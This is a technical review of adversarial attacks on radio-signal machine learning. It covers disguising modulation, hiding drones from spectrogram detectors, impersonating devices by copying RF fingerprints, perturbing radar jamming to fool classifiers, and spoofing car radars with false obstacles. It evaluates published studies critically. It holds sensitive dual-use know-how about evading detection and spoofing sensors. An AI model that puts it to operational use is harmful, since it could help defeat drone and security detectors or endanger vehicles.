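Wang and Wang (2026), in *Secure Communication via Modulation Order Confusion*, use a different method that requires no knowledge of the eavesdropper's classifier. To disguise QPSK as 16-QAM, the sender replaces each QPSK symbol with one of the four 16-QAM points in the same quadrant, chosen at random. If all four are equally likely, the transmitted signal is genuine 16-QAM. As the SNR rose in simulation, the share of signals that four neural networks labelled QPSK fell to zero, because less noise makes the 16 points easier to distinguish.

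This method also causes more bit errors. At unit power, QPSK puts every symbol at ±0.71 in I and Q. 16-QAM uses ±0.32 and ±0.95, so half of the bits have less than half their previous margin against noise, and protecting them as well as before would take 7 dB more power. The bit error rate was between those of ordinary QPSK and ordinary 16-QAM, because a symbol error that stays within the quadrant doesn't cause a bit error.

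The friendly receiver has to know the mapping in this scheme. A version for three antennas removes this requirement because the antennas send components that resemble 4-QAM and add up to 16-QAM at the friendly receiver.

I would not rely much on the secrecy of the mapping. An eavesdropper who decodes the disguised QPSK as 16-QAM still learns each symbol's quadrant, and the quadrant carries all the data. The sender can change the mapping from time to time, but this protects the data much less than encryption would.

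### What the eavesdropper can still learn

A wrong modulation label does not hide the transmission from a simple power detector. Hameed and colleagues say this clearly and treat hiding a signal's presence as a separate problem. An eavesdropper with several antennas can also estimate the sender's direction from the phase differences between them. A perturbation sent from the same antenna as the signal does not hide this, because it arrives from the same direction.

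The eavesdropper can also retrain its network. In the experiments so far, the network had learned from signals at a single SNR. Hameed and colleagues then trained it on signals at 21 noise levels, starting with the cleanest and gradually adding noisier ones. At high SNRs it recognised more than 60 per cent of signals even under an idealised attack that altered the received samples directly, although its training had included no perturbed signals. Stronger perturbations reduced its accuracy again, but they caused many more bit errors unless the sender also lowered the data rate.

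It is less clear how well classical statistics resist adversarial perturbations. Wang and Wang write that these perturbations have limited effect on classifiers built on features chosen by experts. But when Hameed and colleagues tested a decision tree that used such features, it was less accurate than the neural network at most SNRs and about as accurate at some high ones. They tested only one tree on eight modulations, so other statistics may resist better.

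Changing the form of the input is another option. *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (Yuan and Sahay, 2025) studies an eavesdropper who tries to tell trusted from untrusted Wi-Fi transmitters by their hardware defects. Yuan and Sahay used recordings of 30 real devices and added the perturbations digitally. The sender perturbs only the preamble, leaving the data bits unchanged. This could still distort the channel estimate and cause errors, but nearly all packets arrived in the live Wi-Fi test by Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues, which also perturbed the preamble.

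The perturbation cut the accuracy of an eavesdropper unaware of it from 88 per cent to as low as 20 per cent. An eavesdropper whose network used a spectrogram instead of raw samples was still about 60 to 80 per cent accurate. However, the published precision and recall imply that about 77 per cent of the test signals came from trusted devices, so always answering "trusted" would have been about as accurate. When the sender knew about the spectrogram and computed the perturbation against it, accuracy again fell sharply.

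Disguising a signal can draw attention to it. *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (2024) points out that if a military eavesdropper's classifier rejects suspicious inputs, the rejection reveals that someone is sending disguised signals. A sender who wants to go unnoticed may then be worse off than if the classifier had labeled the signal correctly.

### Hiding the transmission itself

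Covert communication aims to keep an eavesdropper from detecting that anyone is transmitting. The traditional method is to transmit at low power, but a detector can still find a weak signal by averaging the received power over enough samples. Averaging N samples reduces the random fluctuation of the noise power to about 1/√N of its mean. A signal at an SNR of −20 dB raises the power by 1 per cent, which is three times the fluctuation after 90,000 samples, or 45 milliseconds at two million samples a second. In practice, the detector also needs an estimate of the noise level accurate to well within 1 per cent, so uncertainty about the noise makes a weak signal harder to detect.

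*Stealth Signals* (Ali, Piran and Arslan, 2025) trains a network to generate signals that look like noise to several learned detectors at once. The generator turns a message and some random numbers into a waveform, and each detector receives its own noisy, faded copy. The detectors and the generator train in turn. Each detector learns to tell its copy from pure noise, while the generator learns to evade all the detectors and keep the message readable.

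In simulations with three, four and five detectors, the detectors flagged 6, 7 and 8 per cent of transmissions respectively. They also flagged 5, 6 and 7 per cent of the periods with no transmission, so they did little better than guessing. When the sender only added random noise to an ordinary signal, they flagged 15 to 22 per cent of transmissions and 10 to 15 per cent of the periods with no transmission.

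The result is less secure than these figures suggest. When Ali and colleagues let the detectors retrain on recent signals, the average score the detectors gave a transmission fell from 0.98 to 0.92 over five rounds, where a score of 1 means the signal is certain to be noise. The generator would have to keep learning too, without access to the detectors' outputs. The bit error rates are also inconsistent. They are below 0.1 per cent in one set of results, but in another they range from 0.5 to 3 per cent at an SNR of 20 dB, depending on the size of the network. The friendly receiver also had perfect information about its channel, which a real receiver would have to estimate from the signal.

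Hiding a message is easier for a sender that has a reason to transmit openly. *Covert Semantic Transmission in ISAC* (2026) hides one in the pulses of a radar that is already transmitting. This does not make the radar itself harder to find. The eavesdropper knows it is on and tries to tell whether its waveform carries data. The study scores detectors by the chance that they rank a waveform with a message above one without, so 0.5 is guessing. Its learned detectors stayed around 0.5 at every SNR from −10 to 25 dB, so less noise did not help them.

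## Hiding drones and imitating devices

A drone that streams video to its pilot has to keep transmitting, but its operator can try to keep an automatic detector from recognising the transmissions, much as a sender can disguise a signal's modulation. The attack has to take a different form because a drone detector searches a wide band for several transmitters at once, whereas a modulation classifier labels one signal that another program has already isolated.

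### Finding drones in a spectrogram

Many drones send and receive two kinds of signal. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (Shulman, 2026) describes a control link that hops between narrow channels and a video link that fills a broad, continuous band. In a spectrogram, the control link appears as short scattered dashes and the video link as wide blocks. The size, spacing and rhythm of these shapes differ between drone models, so a network built to find objects in photographs can learn to find drones in spectrograms.

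YOLO ("you only look once") is a widely used family of such networks. It divides the image into a grid, and each cell proposes several boxes based on preset shapes. *Spectro-Temporal RF Identification using Deep Learning* (2021) replaced the usual shapes with ones suited to radio signals. Each box has a confidence score for each kind of object, and the software reports only boxes whose scores reach a threshold. An attacker can therefore hide a drone by pushing the score of every box around its signals below the threshold, without making the network choose a wrong label.

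### A signal that hides one drone model

*Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (Gazit, Itzhakev et al., 2025) describes the first attack on these detectors with real transmissions. A separate transmitter sends a perturbation while the drone sends its ordinary signals. The perturbation is universal and class-specific, meaning one waveform should hide every transmission from one drone model but leave other models visible. A detector that suddenly missed every drone would probably make its operator suspicious.

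The program computes the waveform to lower the detector's confidence in the target drone model, counting only boxes whose overlap with one of the target's real signals is at least half the combined area of box and signal. It also penalises any change in the scores for other drone models. A weight sets the balance between hiding the target and preserving the other scores.

Earlier attacks on spectrogram networks often changed the pixels of the image, but there may be no radio wave that produces those pixels. Gazit and colleagues instead add the perturbation to the I/Q samples, convert the sum to a spectrogram, and follow the gradient from the detector's output back to the samples, so the result is always a waveform that a radio can send. The waveform lasts about half a millisecond and repeats in a loop, and one spectrogram covers about 8.5 milliseconds. During training, the program shifts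 the waveform by random amounts so that the attacker does not have to synchronise it with the drone.

Phase also matters less here than for a classifier that reads raw samples. Suppose the drone's signal and the perturbation are 20 dB and 10 dB above the noise, respectively. Where the two overlap, the perturbation changes the spectrogram by between −3.3 and +2.4 dB, depending on their relative phase. In the gaps between the drone's bursts, it raises the level by 10.4 dB regardless of its phase. The waveform may therefore work mainly by filling the empty areas around the bursts with misleading patterns, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

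### What the attacker needs to know

Gazit and colleagues recorded four DJI drone models (the Mavic 2 Zoom, Mavic Pro, Mavic Air and Matrice 600) in a shielded room. They trained four versions of YOLO and an older detector, Faster R-CNN, on 40 per cent of the data, and kept another 40 per cent for the attacker's surrogates. In the digital tests, they added the perturbation to recordings at a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −10 dB, so it had a tenth of the drone signal's power.

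They scored the detectors by average precision. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct. Average precision is the average of that share as the threshold falls and the detector finds more of the real signals. A perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the scores for the Mavic 2 Zoom.

| Basis for the perturbation | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 | YOLOv11 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
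| No attack | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Random noise of equal power | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| The target detector itself | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| One surrogate of the same design | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Surrogates of all five designs | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Surrogates of the four other designs | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

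An attacker with a copy of the detector could hide the Mavic 2 Zoom almost completely. Without a copy, the attacker still reduced detection far more than noise did, but the detectors kept some ability to find the drone. Their average score was 0.52 when the attacker did not know the detector's design and 0.35 when the attacker's surrogates included that design. Even the less informed attacker had training data from the same drones and shielded room as the detector's owner.

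The other drones were still detected. Their average score was between 0.92 and 0.97 for all five surrogate designs, only slightly lower than without an attack.

The attack was less reliable for other target drones. It hardly worked for the Mavic Pro, whose score stayed at 0.90 on YOLOv5 and 0.92 on Faster R-CNN. On YOLOv5, the three drones that were supposed to stay visible averaged 0.84, lower than the Mavic Pro. The Matrice 600's score ranged from 0.03 on YOLOv11 to 0.80 on YOLOv8. An attacker who cannot test the waveform on the real detector would not know which result to expect.

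### Misses over the air

For the live test, Gazit and colleagues chose the waveform computed on surrogates of all five designs. They transmitted it in an office where a Mavic 2 Zoom and the other three drones were switched on. They counted a signal as missed unless the detector drew a sufficiently accurate box around it with a confidence of at least 0.4. The table gives the share of the Mavic 2 Zoom's signals that each detector missed under attack, with the share missed without an attack in brackets.

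| Distance | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 | YOLOv11 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 100% (1.7%) | 100% (1.0%) | 71.5% (0.7%) | 100% (0.4%) | 90.3% (3.9%) |
| 5 m | 100% (0.9%) | 100% (0.2%) | 100% (5.2%) | 100% (1.7%) | 90.7% (2.9%) |
| 7 m | 100% (3.0%) | 99.5% (1.3%) | 100% (9.6%) | 100% (3.0%) | 87.5% (7.6%) |

In 11 of the 15 cases, the detector missed at least 99 per cent of the target's signals. It missed between 3 and 18 per cent of the other drones' signals, at most 12 percentage points more than in the test without an attack. Faster R-CNN missed fewer of the other drones' signals under attack at all three distances, so conditions probably varied a good deal between recordings.

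The attack seems to work better over the air than in digital tests, although a real channel normally weakens a perturbation. Much of this may be because the two tests used different measures. If an attack lowers the confidence of every correct box to 0.3, a detector with a threshold of 0.4 misses all of them. Average precision can still be high, because it also counts detections at lower thresholds. An operator might recover some of the missed drones by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms.

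The live test also had no control in which the second transmitter sent plain noise. Noise of equal power was harmless in the digital tests and would probably have done little harm in the office too, but the live figures alone are not enough to separate the effect of the computed pattern from that of having another transmitter on the air. The continued detection of the other drones is not conclusive either. The target stayed on one predetermined channel while the others chose their own, so some of them may have been detected because they were on frequencies that the perturbation barely affected.

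### Range and flight

Gazit and colleagues adjusted the transmitter's power so that the perturbation arrived at the same strength as in the digital tests. The results at 3, 5 and 7 metres therefore show that the waveform still works despite different reflections in an office, but not how far away it would work. A detector that protects an airport has to find drones at hundreds or thousands of metres.

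A transmitter on the ground might produce a PSR of −10 dB at the detector when the drone is 100 metres away. If the drone flies out to a kilometre, its signal weakens by 20 dB in open air while the perturbation stays the same. The PSR is then +10 dB, so the perturbation has ten times the power of the drone's signal and is easy to notice. The attacker would have to keep adjusting the transmitter's power without being able to measure what the detector receives.

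A transmitter on the drone solves this problem, because both signals weaken together. But once the perturbation falls below the noise, it no longer fills the empty parts of the spectrogram. An onboard transmitter could also drown out the pilot's commands if they share its frequencies, since it is much closer to the drone's receiver than the pilot is. The office tests did not measure how the perturbation affected the drone's own link.

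The drones in the experiment were switched on but not flying. In flight, a drone's antenna turns relative to the detector and the reflections change constantly. The drone may also change channel to escape interference, which the researchers prevented by fixing the target's channel. An attacker could do the same, but a drone that stays on one channel is easier to jam. The experiment shows that a computed waveform can hide a drone model from a detector at close range, but not whether it could do so on a mission.

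### Detectors that fail without an attack

High accuracy on recorded drone signals can also mislead, because many data sets consist of a few long recordings cut into short pieces. If pieces of one recording end up in both the training and test data, a network can score well by recognising the room, the interference or the receiver settings. Shulman tested this by having a program tell apart two drone models in DroneRF, a public data set with only four recordings of each. When the pieces were split at random between training and test data, the program scored 0.74, where 1 is perfect. When it was tested only on recordings absent from training, the score fell to 0.46, no better than guessing.

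This problem may affect the drone-hiding results too. Gazit and colleagues do not say whether they kept each recording within one part of their data. If they split recordings across parts, the detectors and the attacker's surrogates may have learned some of the same accidental features. Perturbations would then transfer between them more easily than between systems trained on separate recordings.

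Detectors also lose accuracy outside the laboratory. In *Compact convolutional neural networks for AI-based drone detection system*, Farkas, Fazekas and colleagues (2026) built a small network to recognise the analogue video signals of first-person-view attack drones. They trained it on about 20 seconds of video transmission and a similar length of background. Their first version reached 99.28 per cent accuracy in training, but its predictions were unreliable on live signals. On *A2A-UAV* (2026), a data set recorded from one drone while others flew nearby, five networks identified the correct drone model out of 13 only 52 to 69 per cent of the time.

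A detector can also report a drone that isn't there. In *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection*, Upadhyay, Paudyal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical detector on the received power in 20 slices of spectrum. It correctly confirmed 59 of 60 scans in which a drone was connected to its controller, and rejected all 20 scans with neither present. But it also confirmed a drone in 30 of 60 scans in which only the controller was on.

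Training on controller-only scans helped, but an ordinary threshold still gave a false confirmation in 35 per cent of these scans, while finding 90 per cent of the real drones. A stricter rule cut the false confirmations to 5 per cent, but confirmed only 40 per cent of the real drones and left 42 per cent of all scans undecided. A controller left switched on could therefore serve as a decoy against a detector like this, which is even simpler than the imitation broadcasts that Ukrainians reportedly used against AeroScope.

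### Telling identical radios apart

Radio fingerprinting, which recognises a device by its small hardware defects, should catch even imitations that copy the signal's format correctly. For example, a device meant to transmit at 868.1 MHz whose oscillator runs two parts per million too fast transmits about 1,740 Hz too high, so its phase gains about 1.7 extra turns every millisecond. If its Q branch is slightly stronger than its I branch, a signal that should trace a circle when plotted traces a slight ellipse instead. A small constant voltage in the signal shifts the ellipse's centre.

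The network learns the combination of errors from many labelled packets. Those packets also contain errors from the receiver's own imperfect oscillator and mixer, as well as changes made by the channel. Engineers long expected fingerprints to be hard to forge, because an attacker who records a packet and plays it back adds the errors of their own receiver and transmitter.

*Cross-channel Specific Emitter Identification and Verification via Signal Envelope* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes identification, which decides which known device sent a signal, from verification, which decides whether a signal came from the device it claims. A system that admits only known devices needs verification, or at least the ability to answer "none of these". *IriSig-Spoof* (2026) provides real recordings for testing this on satellite messages. The message format is public, so anyone with a software-defined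 radio can produce a correctly formatted message, and the receiver has to reject those from unauthorised transmitters nearby.

An untargeted attack is enough to lock a device out of a network or to escape tracking. To enter a network, an attacker needs a signal that the system attributes to an authorised device, and perhaps to one with particular privileges.

### Preventing recognition

Ma and colleagues compared these goals on a system that identifies ten LoRa radios. They collected 36,000 packets from each radio for training. Before the network received a packet, software removed the carrier frequency offset and converted the preamble into a spectrogram designed to cancel the effect of the channel. Three types of network identified the radios with more than 92 per cent accuracy on several days.

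An attacker with full knowledge of the convolutional network cut its accuracy from 97.6 to 5.2 per cent by adding a perturbation with a thousandth of the signal's power (a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −30 dB). Noise of the same power had almost no effect.

Making the network attribute packets to a particular radio took much more power than destroying recognition. At −30 dB, only 21.3 per cent of packets were attributed to the chosen radio. The share rose to 71.6 per cent at −25 dB and 98.9 per cent at −5 dB, where the perturbation has nearly a third of the signal's power. That is about 300 times the power that was enough to destroy recognition. The test packets all came from the ten known radios, so the experiment shows one authorised device passing as another, but it did not test whether an outsider's radio could do the same.

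Universal perturbations blur the difference between hiding a device and imitating another. As their power increased, the network attributed more packets to one radio, until it attributed every packet to that radio. The success rate stopped at 90 per cent because the packets that really came from that radio were still correctly identified. In a sense the attacker impersonates a device, but the network's weaknesses determine which one.

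A universal perturbation needed roughly 250 times as much power to fool the convolutional network about as often as it fooled the more vulnerable of the two recurrent networks. Perturbations transferred between the two recurrent types at rates of 87 per cent or more, but the rate fell as low as 49 per cent between recurrent and convolutional networks.

The perturbations also worked on packets recorded months later. Ma and colleagues computed them from packets recorded in August 2022 and added them to packets from late December and early January, and the success rate hardly changed. Any change in the radios' hardware errors over those four months was too small to stop the attack. As in their preamble test, however, the researchers added every perturbation in software.

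### Passing as an authorised device

An attacker may not need to compute a perturbation. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) tested a network that identified four software-defined radios from raw I/Q samples. The network reached 99.95 per cent accuracy in training, but two hours later, with the radios in different places, it misidentified the fourth radio as the third 98.7 per cent of the time.

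The attacker in this study used another radio of the same model, two metres from the receiver. Replaying recordings of the authorised radios succeeded 95.96 per cent of the time. When the authorised radios always sent the same frame, the attacker only had to send that frame too, without imitating any hardware errors, and the network attributed 98 per cent of the copies to the fourth radio. When all the radios sent random data instead, the network's attributions were more spread out, and the most common one accounted for 48 per cent.

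The network had only four possible answers, all of them authorised radios, so these success rates are less alarming than they sound. The results were more telling when the researchers let the network reject any signal for which its confidence was below 95 per cent. It rejected only 21 per cent of the attacker's frames in one test and 5 per cent in the other. It misidentified the rest with high confidence, although it had never encountered the attacker's radio, apparently because it had learned the frame and the receiver's surroundings along with the hardware errors.

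### Copying a chosen device

*Replicating the Signature* (Albousayri and Hamdaoui, 2026) imitates a particular device by copying its hardware errors. The attacker's receiver records the target's transmissions, and a neural network estimates eight errors, including the frequency offset and the imbalance between I and Q. A mathematical model of the transmitter then generates new packets that contain those errors and whatever message the attacker wants. To train the neural network, the program rebuilds each recorded packet from the estimates and reduces the difference between the copy and the original, so nobody has to measure the true errors.

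This approach does not depend on the weaknesses of a particular classifier. The researchers tested it on inexpensive Bluetooth boards of the same model, with an attacker who had no access to the victim's receiver or its network. A network trained to recognise 12 devices attributed more than 97 per cent of the forged packets to the intended device, compared with 8 per cent expected by chance. A second version adds a small perturbation computed on a surrogate model, but both versions exceeded 97 per cent, so most of the success came from copying the errors.

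A perturbation alone did much worse, and a weak one was only slightly better than guessing. A stronger one reached about 63 per cent when the attacker had the victim's receiver and network, but it also corrupted nearly 15 per cent of the bits, so the receiver might have attributed the signal to the imitated device without being able to read the message. In *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had trained a generator to imitate fingerprints and tested it in simulation. When Albousayri and Hamdaoui rebuilt that attack, it worked very well with full access to the victim's system and failed without it.

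Impersonation gets harder as the number of known devices grows. With 31 devices, the forged packets passed as the intended device 40 to 50 per cent of the time, depending on the version of the attack. Some boards have such similar errors that a copy of one resembles another. This similarity also makes it harder for the network to identify the real devices, so an operator cannot simply enrol more devices to improve security.

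Albousayri and Hamdaoui also transmitted the forged packets. The attacker's radio adds its own errors, mainly a frequency shift of about 870 Hz. Measuring these errors and subtracting them in advance raised the success rate by up to 20 per cent, so the attack worked nearly as well as when the packets went straight into the network. It became less successful as the signal grew noisier, from 1.5 metres with a clear line of sight to 7 metres in a room full of reflections. As with the hidden drone, nobody has shown what happens at longer range.

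How easily the victim's network was deceived depended more on its input than on its design. Networks that received the signal's rate of phase change were the hardest to deceive, and they were also the most accurate at recognising real devices when the location or channel changed. But every network in the study had to assign each packet to one of a set of known devices. A system that compares a packet with its claimed source and rejects a poor match would be harder to deceive with forgeries.

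## Misleading radars that classify echoes and jamming

Unlike a drone detector or a fingerprinting system, a radar has an exact copy of the signal it is looking for, because it sent that signal. Its receiver can use the copy to suppress almost everything else, including most adversarial perturbations. This protects a neural network only if the network processes the receiver's output after suppression. Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* that networks that process raw I/Q samples are becoming the mainstream design for recognising jamming, and those networks lack this protection.

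### Matched filtering

A radar pulse needs enough energy for a faint echo to stand out from the noise. If the transmitter's peak power is limited, only a longer pulse can add energy, but a long pulse makes it harder to separate targets at similar ranges. A 100-microsecond pulse spans 15 kilometres of range, so the echoes of two aircraft 5 kilometres apart overlap. Many radars therefore sweep the frequency during the pulse (a "chirp"), for example across 10 MHz, and compress the echo in the receiver.

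The matched filter does the compression. It slides a copy of the transmitted pulse s along the received samples x, multiplies the samples that line up, and adds the products:

y[n] = Σₖ x[k] s*[k − n]

The asterisk means the filter reverses the phase of each sample in the copy. When the copy lines up with an echo, the phases cancel and all the products add up. At other positions, the products point in different directions and mostly cancel. This shrinks the 100-microsecond echo to a peak about 0.1 microseconds wide, which corresponds to 15 metres of range.

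The filter's gain is the pulse's length multiplied by its bandwidth, known as the time-bandwidth product. Here it is 100 microseconds × 10 MHz = 1,000, or 30 dB.

Suppose the pulse fills 1,000 samples and the echo has an amplitude of 1 in each. At the peak, the filter sums the echo's samples to an amplitude of 1,000, which is a power of 1,000,000. A perturbation with a tenth of the echo's power has an amplitude of about 0.32. If its phases are unrelated to the pulse's, its samples mostly cancel in the filter's sum, typically leaving an amplitude of about 0.32 × √1,000, or 10, which is a power of 100. The filter therefore lowers the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) from −10 dB to −40 dB.

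A network that reads the samples before the filter receives the perturbation at the full −10 dB. To restore that ratio for a network that reads the filter's output, the attacker would need 1,000 times the power, which would make the perturbation far stronger than the echo. The attacker could instead shape the perturbation like the pulse, but the filter would compress it into a separate peak and the radar would report another object.

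### False-target jamming

Noise jamming suffers the same loss. With a time-bandwidth product of 1,000, a jammer needs about 1,000 times as much power to match the peak of a copied pulse with noise. A false-target jammer therefore records the radar's pulse and sends back altered copies, each with its own strength A, delay τ and phase shift φ:

x[n] = Σᵢ Aᵢ s[n − τᵢ] e^(jφᵢ)

The filter compresses each copy into a separate peak, so the radar detects an object at each peak's range. In Xing and colleagues' simulations, "dense" false-target jamming consists of three to six copies with delays of 1 to 10 microseconds, which would put the false objects 150 to 1,500 metres behind the jammer. In another type of jamming, the jammer samples slices of the pulse and retransmits them.

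A cognitive radar adapts its transmissions and processing to what it observes. To respond to jamming, it must identify the type, because a countermeasure that works against one type may be useless against another. Changing frequency can avoid noise confined to one band, but a jammer that copies the radar's pulses can copy them at the new frequency too. A neural network can classify the jamming so that the radar chooses a countermeasure automatically, but a misclassification may lead it to choose the wrong one.

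### Earlier work on disguising a radar's pulses

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2023, *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples*) studied a radar that disguises its pulses from an enemy receiver. The receiver converted each signal into a colour spectrogram, and a neural network identified the waveform from it.

A program cannot convert an altered spectrogram back into a radio signal, because a spectrogram lacks the phase. The researchers therefore kept the full Fourier transform, including the phase. They traced the gradient from the network's output back through the colouring step, changed the Fourier values, and inverted the transform to get a waveform. Gazit and colleagues later hid drones with a similar method for converting spectrograms into samples.

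The researchers simulated three waveforms at signal-to-noise ratios (SNR) from −10 to 10 dB. They computed perturbations on five surrogate networks and tested them on four smaller networks. They reported an average success rate above 60 per cent. Across all 20 pairs of networks, the version of the attack that alters only the picture succeeded 63 per cent of the time, and the version that yields a waveform succeeded 59 per cent of the time.

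These rates are hard to interpret because the networks had only three labels to choose from. If the three waveforms were equally common, a network that gave every signal the same label would be wrong 66.7 per cent of the time, and many of the individual results are within one percentage point of that figure. The perturbations may have caused the networks to give nearly all signals the same label. The tests also left out the radio channel and did not measure whether the altered pulse still worked for the radar that sent it.

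### A perturbation hidden in the jamming

In an October 2026 study, Xing and colleagues from China's National University of Defense Technology considered an attacker who is already jamming a radar, with false targets or another method, and adds a small perturbation to the jamming. The false targets are meant to deceive the radar's ordinary processing, while the perturbation makes its network misclassify the jamming.

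The researchers simulated a 20-microsecond pulse with a bandwidth of 10 MHz, giving a time-bandwidth product of 200. They produced 1,000 signals for each of ten types of jamming, six simple and four composite. Each signal had 2,000 I/Q samples, scaled to between −1 and 1. The perturbation could change any I or Q value by at most 0.05. The researchers did not report a perturbation-to-signal power ratio (PSR). For a single pulse at full amplitude, the limit implies a PSR of at most about −23 dB, but the ratio is higher where the jamming is weaker.

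The experiment used nine trained networks: four convolutional, three recurrent and two transformers. Each correctly classified more than 98 per cent of the unaltered test signals. Each also served as the surrogate for attacks on the other eight, which gave 72 surrogate-target pairs.

To make the perturbation transfer better, the program cuts the signal at random points into three segments. It distorts each segment separately by shifting it slightly in time and then either adding noise or rotating the phase. It averages the gradient over ten such versions, takes a small step, and repeats the process 20 times.

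On average, the perturbations made the target network misclassify 67.01 per cent of the signals, compared with 56.65 per cent for the best of eight older methods. The table compares these two methods on transfers between different families of networks.

| Surrogate | Target | Best older method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Recurrent | 63.3% | 76.9% |
| Convolutional | Transformer | 33.6% | 52.7% |
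| Recurrent | Convolutional | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| Recurrent | Transformer | 37.0% | 42.6% |
| Transformer | Convolutional | 51.4% | 66.5% |
| Transformer | Recurrent | 60.4% | 71.2% |

The advantage ranged from 1.5 to 19 percentage points. Transformers were the hardest targets for both methods, and attacks that used a recurrent surrogate succeeded against them less than half the time.

Much of the result depends on cutting the signal into segments. When the researchers distorted the whole signal at once, the average success rate fell to 47 per cent, below that of the best older method. Using more than three segments added little. The new method transferred better but was less effective against the surrogate itself, fooling it 85 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for a simpler attack.

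An attack does not always work better when the surrogate's gradient is more like the target's. Xing and colleagues tracked this similarity during the 20 steps, with a convolutional surrogate and three different targets. The best older method had the more closely aligned gradients for almost all of the second half of the run, yet the new method fooled more networks. Against one convolutional target, the new method succeeded 96 per cent of the time and the older method 78 per cent. The researchers suggest that the new method finds broader regions of high loss, where a small difference between two networks matters less. Gradient alignment describes how the loss changes close to one signal, so it may not predict the outcome of many steps.

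The attack affected some types of jamming less than others, and it hardly moved the internal representations of sweeping noise, noise with a comb-shaped spectrum and one of the composites. The study counted any misclassification as a success, so it did not test whether a jammer could make the radar choose a particular ineffective countermeasure.

### Checks on the radar's own processing

Xing and colleagues tested whether the perturbation spoils the false targets by passing dense false-target jamming through a matched filter with and without it. The perturbation did not measurably lower the highest peak (a loss of 0.000 dB), but it raised the noise floor, the average level away from the peaks, by 5.812 dB.

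The unchanged peak is expected because the filter adds up the copied pulse and largely cancels a perturbation unlike it. Almost any perturbation this small should therefore leave the peak intact. The researchers did not report the same check for the older methods, which would probably have passed it too.

The higher noise floor matters more because the perturbation nearly quadrupled its power. Radars commonly use a constant false alarm rate detector, which compares the signal level at each range with the levels at neighbouring ranges and raises the detection threshold when those levels rise. The study describes the increase as within such a detector's tolerance, but reports no test with one. The strong false targets would probably still exceed the higher threshold, but a weak real echo might not. An unexplained rise in noise could also reveal the attack, although the rise would be smaller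 in a receiver with more noise of its own.

The researchers also tested time shifts, phase rotations and added noise. They selected 256 perturbed signals that already fooled a network, and counted a later success only if the network would still have classified the unperturbed signal correctly. The new perturbations always fooled it at shifts of up to 30 samples and at all phase rotations. The success rate of some older perturbations fell to about 72 per cent.

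However, each distortion affected the jamming and its perturbation together. This is realistic for a jammer that transmits both, and it avoids the phase problem of a separate emitter. The distortions did not include reflections that arrive at different times or the frequency shifts caused by fast manoeuvres. The study's signal model also contains no echo from a real target.

Computation time is another obstacle. The program averaged 0.8 seconds per signal, 40,000 times the length of the pulse. A jammer could prepare perturbations in advance for a radar that repeats the same pulse, but a cognitive radar may well change its waveform. Xing and colleagues propose a network that generates the perturbation in one pass, and leave tests on radio hardware to future work. All the evidence for this attack comes from simulations using data the researchers created, because recordings of military engagements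 are classified.

### Falsifying the measurement or exploiting the network

An attacker can mislead a sensing system without exploiting any weakness in its network, by reproducing the measurement that a different event would have caused. *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues, 2026) calls this a physical deepfake and distinguishes it from an adversarial example, which keeps the measurement close to the truth and exploits an error in the program that interprets it. Even a perfect program would give the wrong answer when it received a physical deepfake.

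The jamming study combines the two approaches. Its false targets falsify the measurement, so a human operator looking at the peaks would also see objects that are not there. The added perturbation exploits the network, so retraining might remove its effect, but the false peaks would remain.

Evidence from real transmissions is stronger for attacks on a radar's measurements, especially against short-range millimetre-wave radars. Cars use these radars to keep their distance and brake in an emergency.

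### False obstacles for cars

A car radar typically transmits a rapid series of chirps and listens at the same time. It mixes each returning chirp with the one it is sending. Because the frequency keeps rising, the delayed echo has a slightly lower frequency than the outgoing signal, and the difference gives the distance:

f = 2dS/c

Here d is the distance, c the speed of light and S the rate at which the frequency rises. If S is 10 MHz per microsecond, the echo from an object 30 metres away returns after 0.2 microseconds, which produces a frequency difference of 2 MHz. The change in phase from one chirp to the next gives the speed, and the differences between several receiving antennas give the direction.

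Mixing protects the radar much as a matched filter does, because it spreads a signal unlike the chirp over many difference frequencies. But a delayed copy of the chirp produces a sharp peak at a false distance. If the attacker also advances the phase steadily from chirp to chirp, the false object appears to move.

Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Who is in Control?*, tested this on a self-driving Lincoln MKZ with a 60 GHz radar. They drove it at about 10 miles an hour in an open parking lot while roadside transmitters spoofed the radar. They then fed the radar's detections to Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving program, to find out what the car would have done.

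A false obstacle 13 metres ahead made the program keep the car stationary after a traffic light turned green. In a scenario at 50 kilometres an hour, a false obstacle at 27 metres made it brake hard, and in other scenarios it changed lanes. Two transmitters together could also make a real obstacle 40 metres ahead appear about 4 metres to the side, so that the program accelerated toward it.

The attackers' equipment needed at least a microsecond to recognise the radar's signal, so an immediate reply would have put the false obstacle more than 150 metres down the road. The attackers instead replied during a later group of chirps, which worked because the radar repeated the same pattern. When the researchers gave each chirp a random starting phase, the false obstacle's signal spread out instead of forming a peak. Random phases would not stop a simple repeater, but a repeater can only create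 false objects that appear farther from the radar than the repeater itself.

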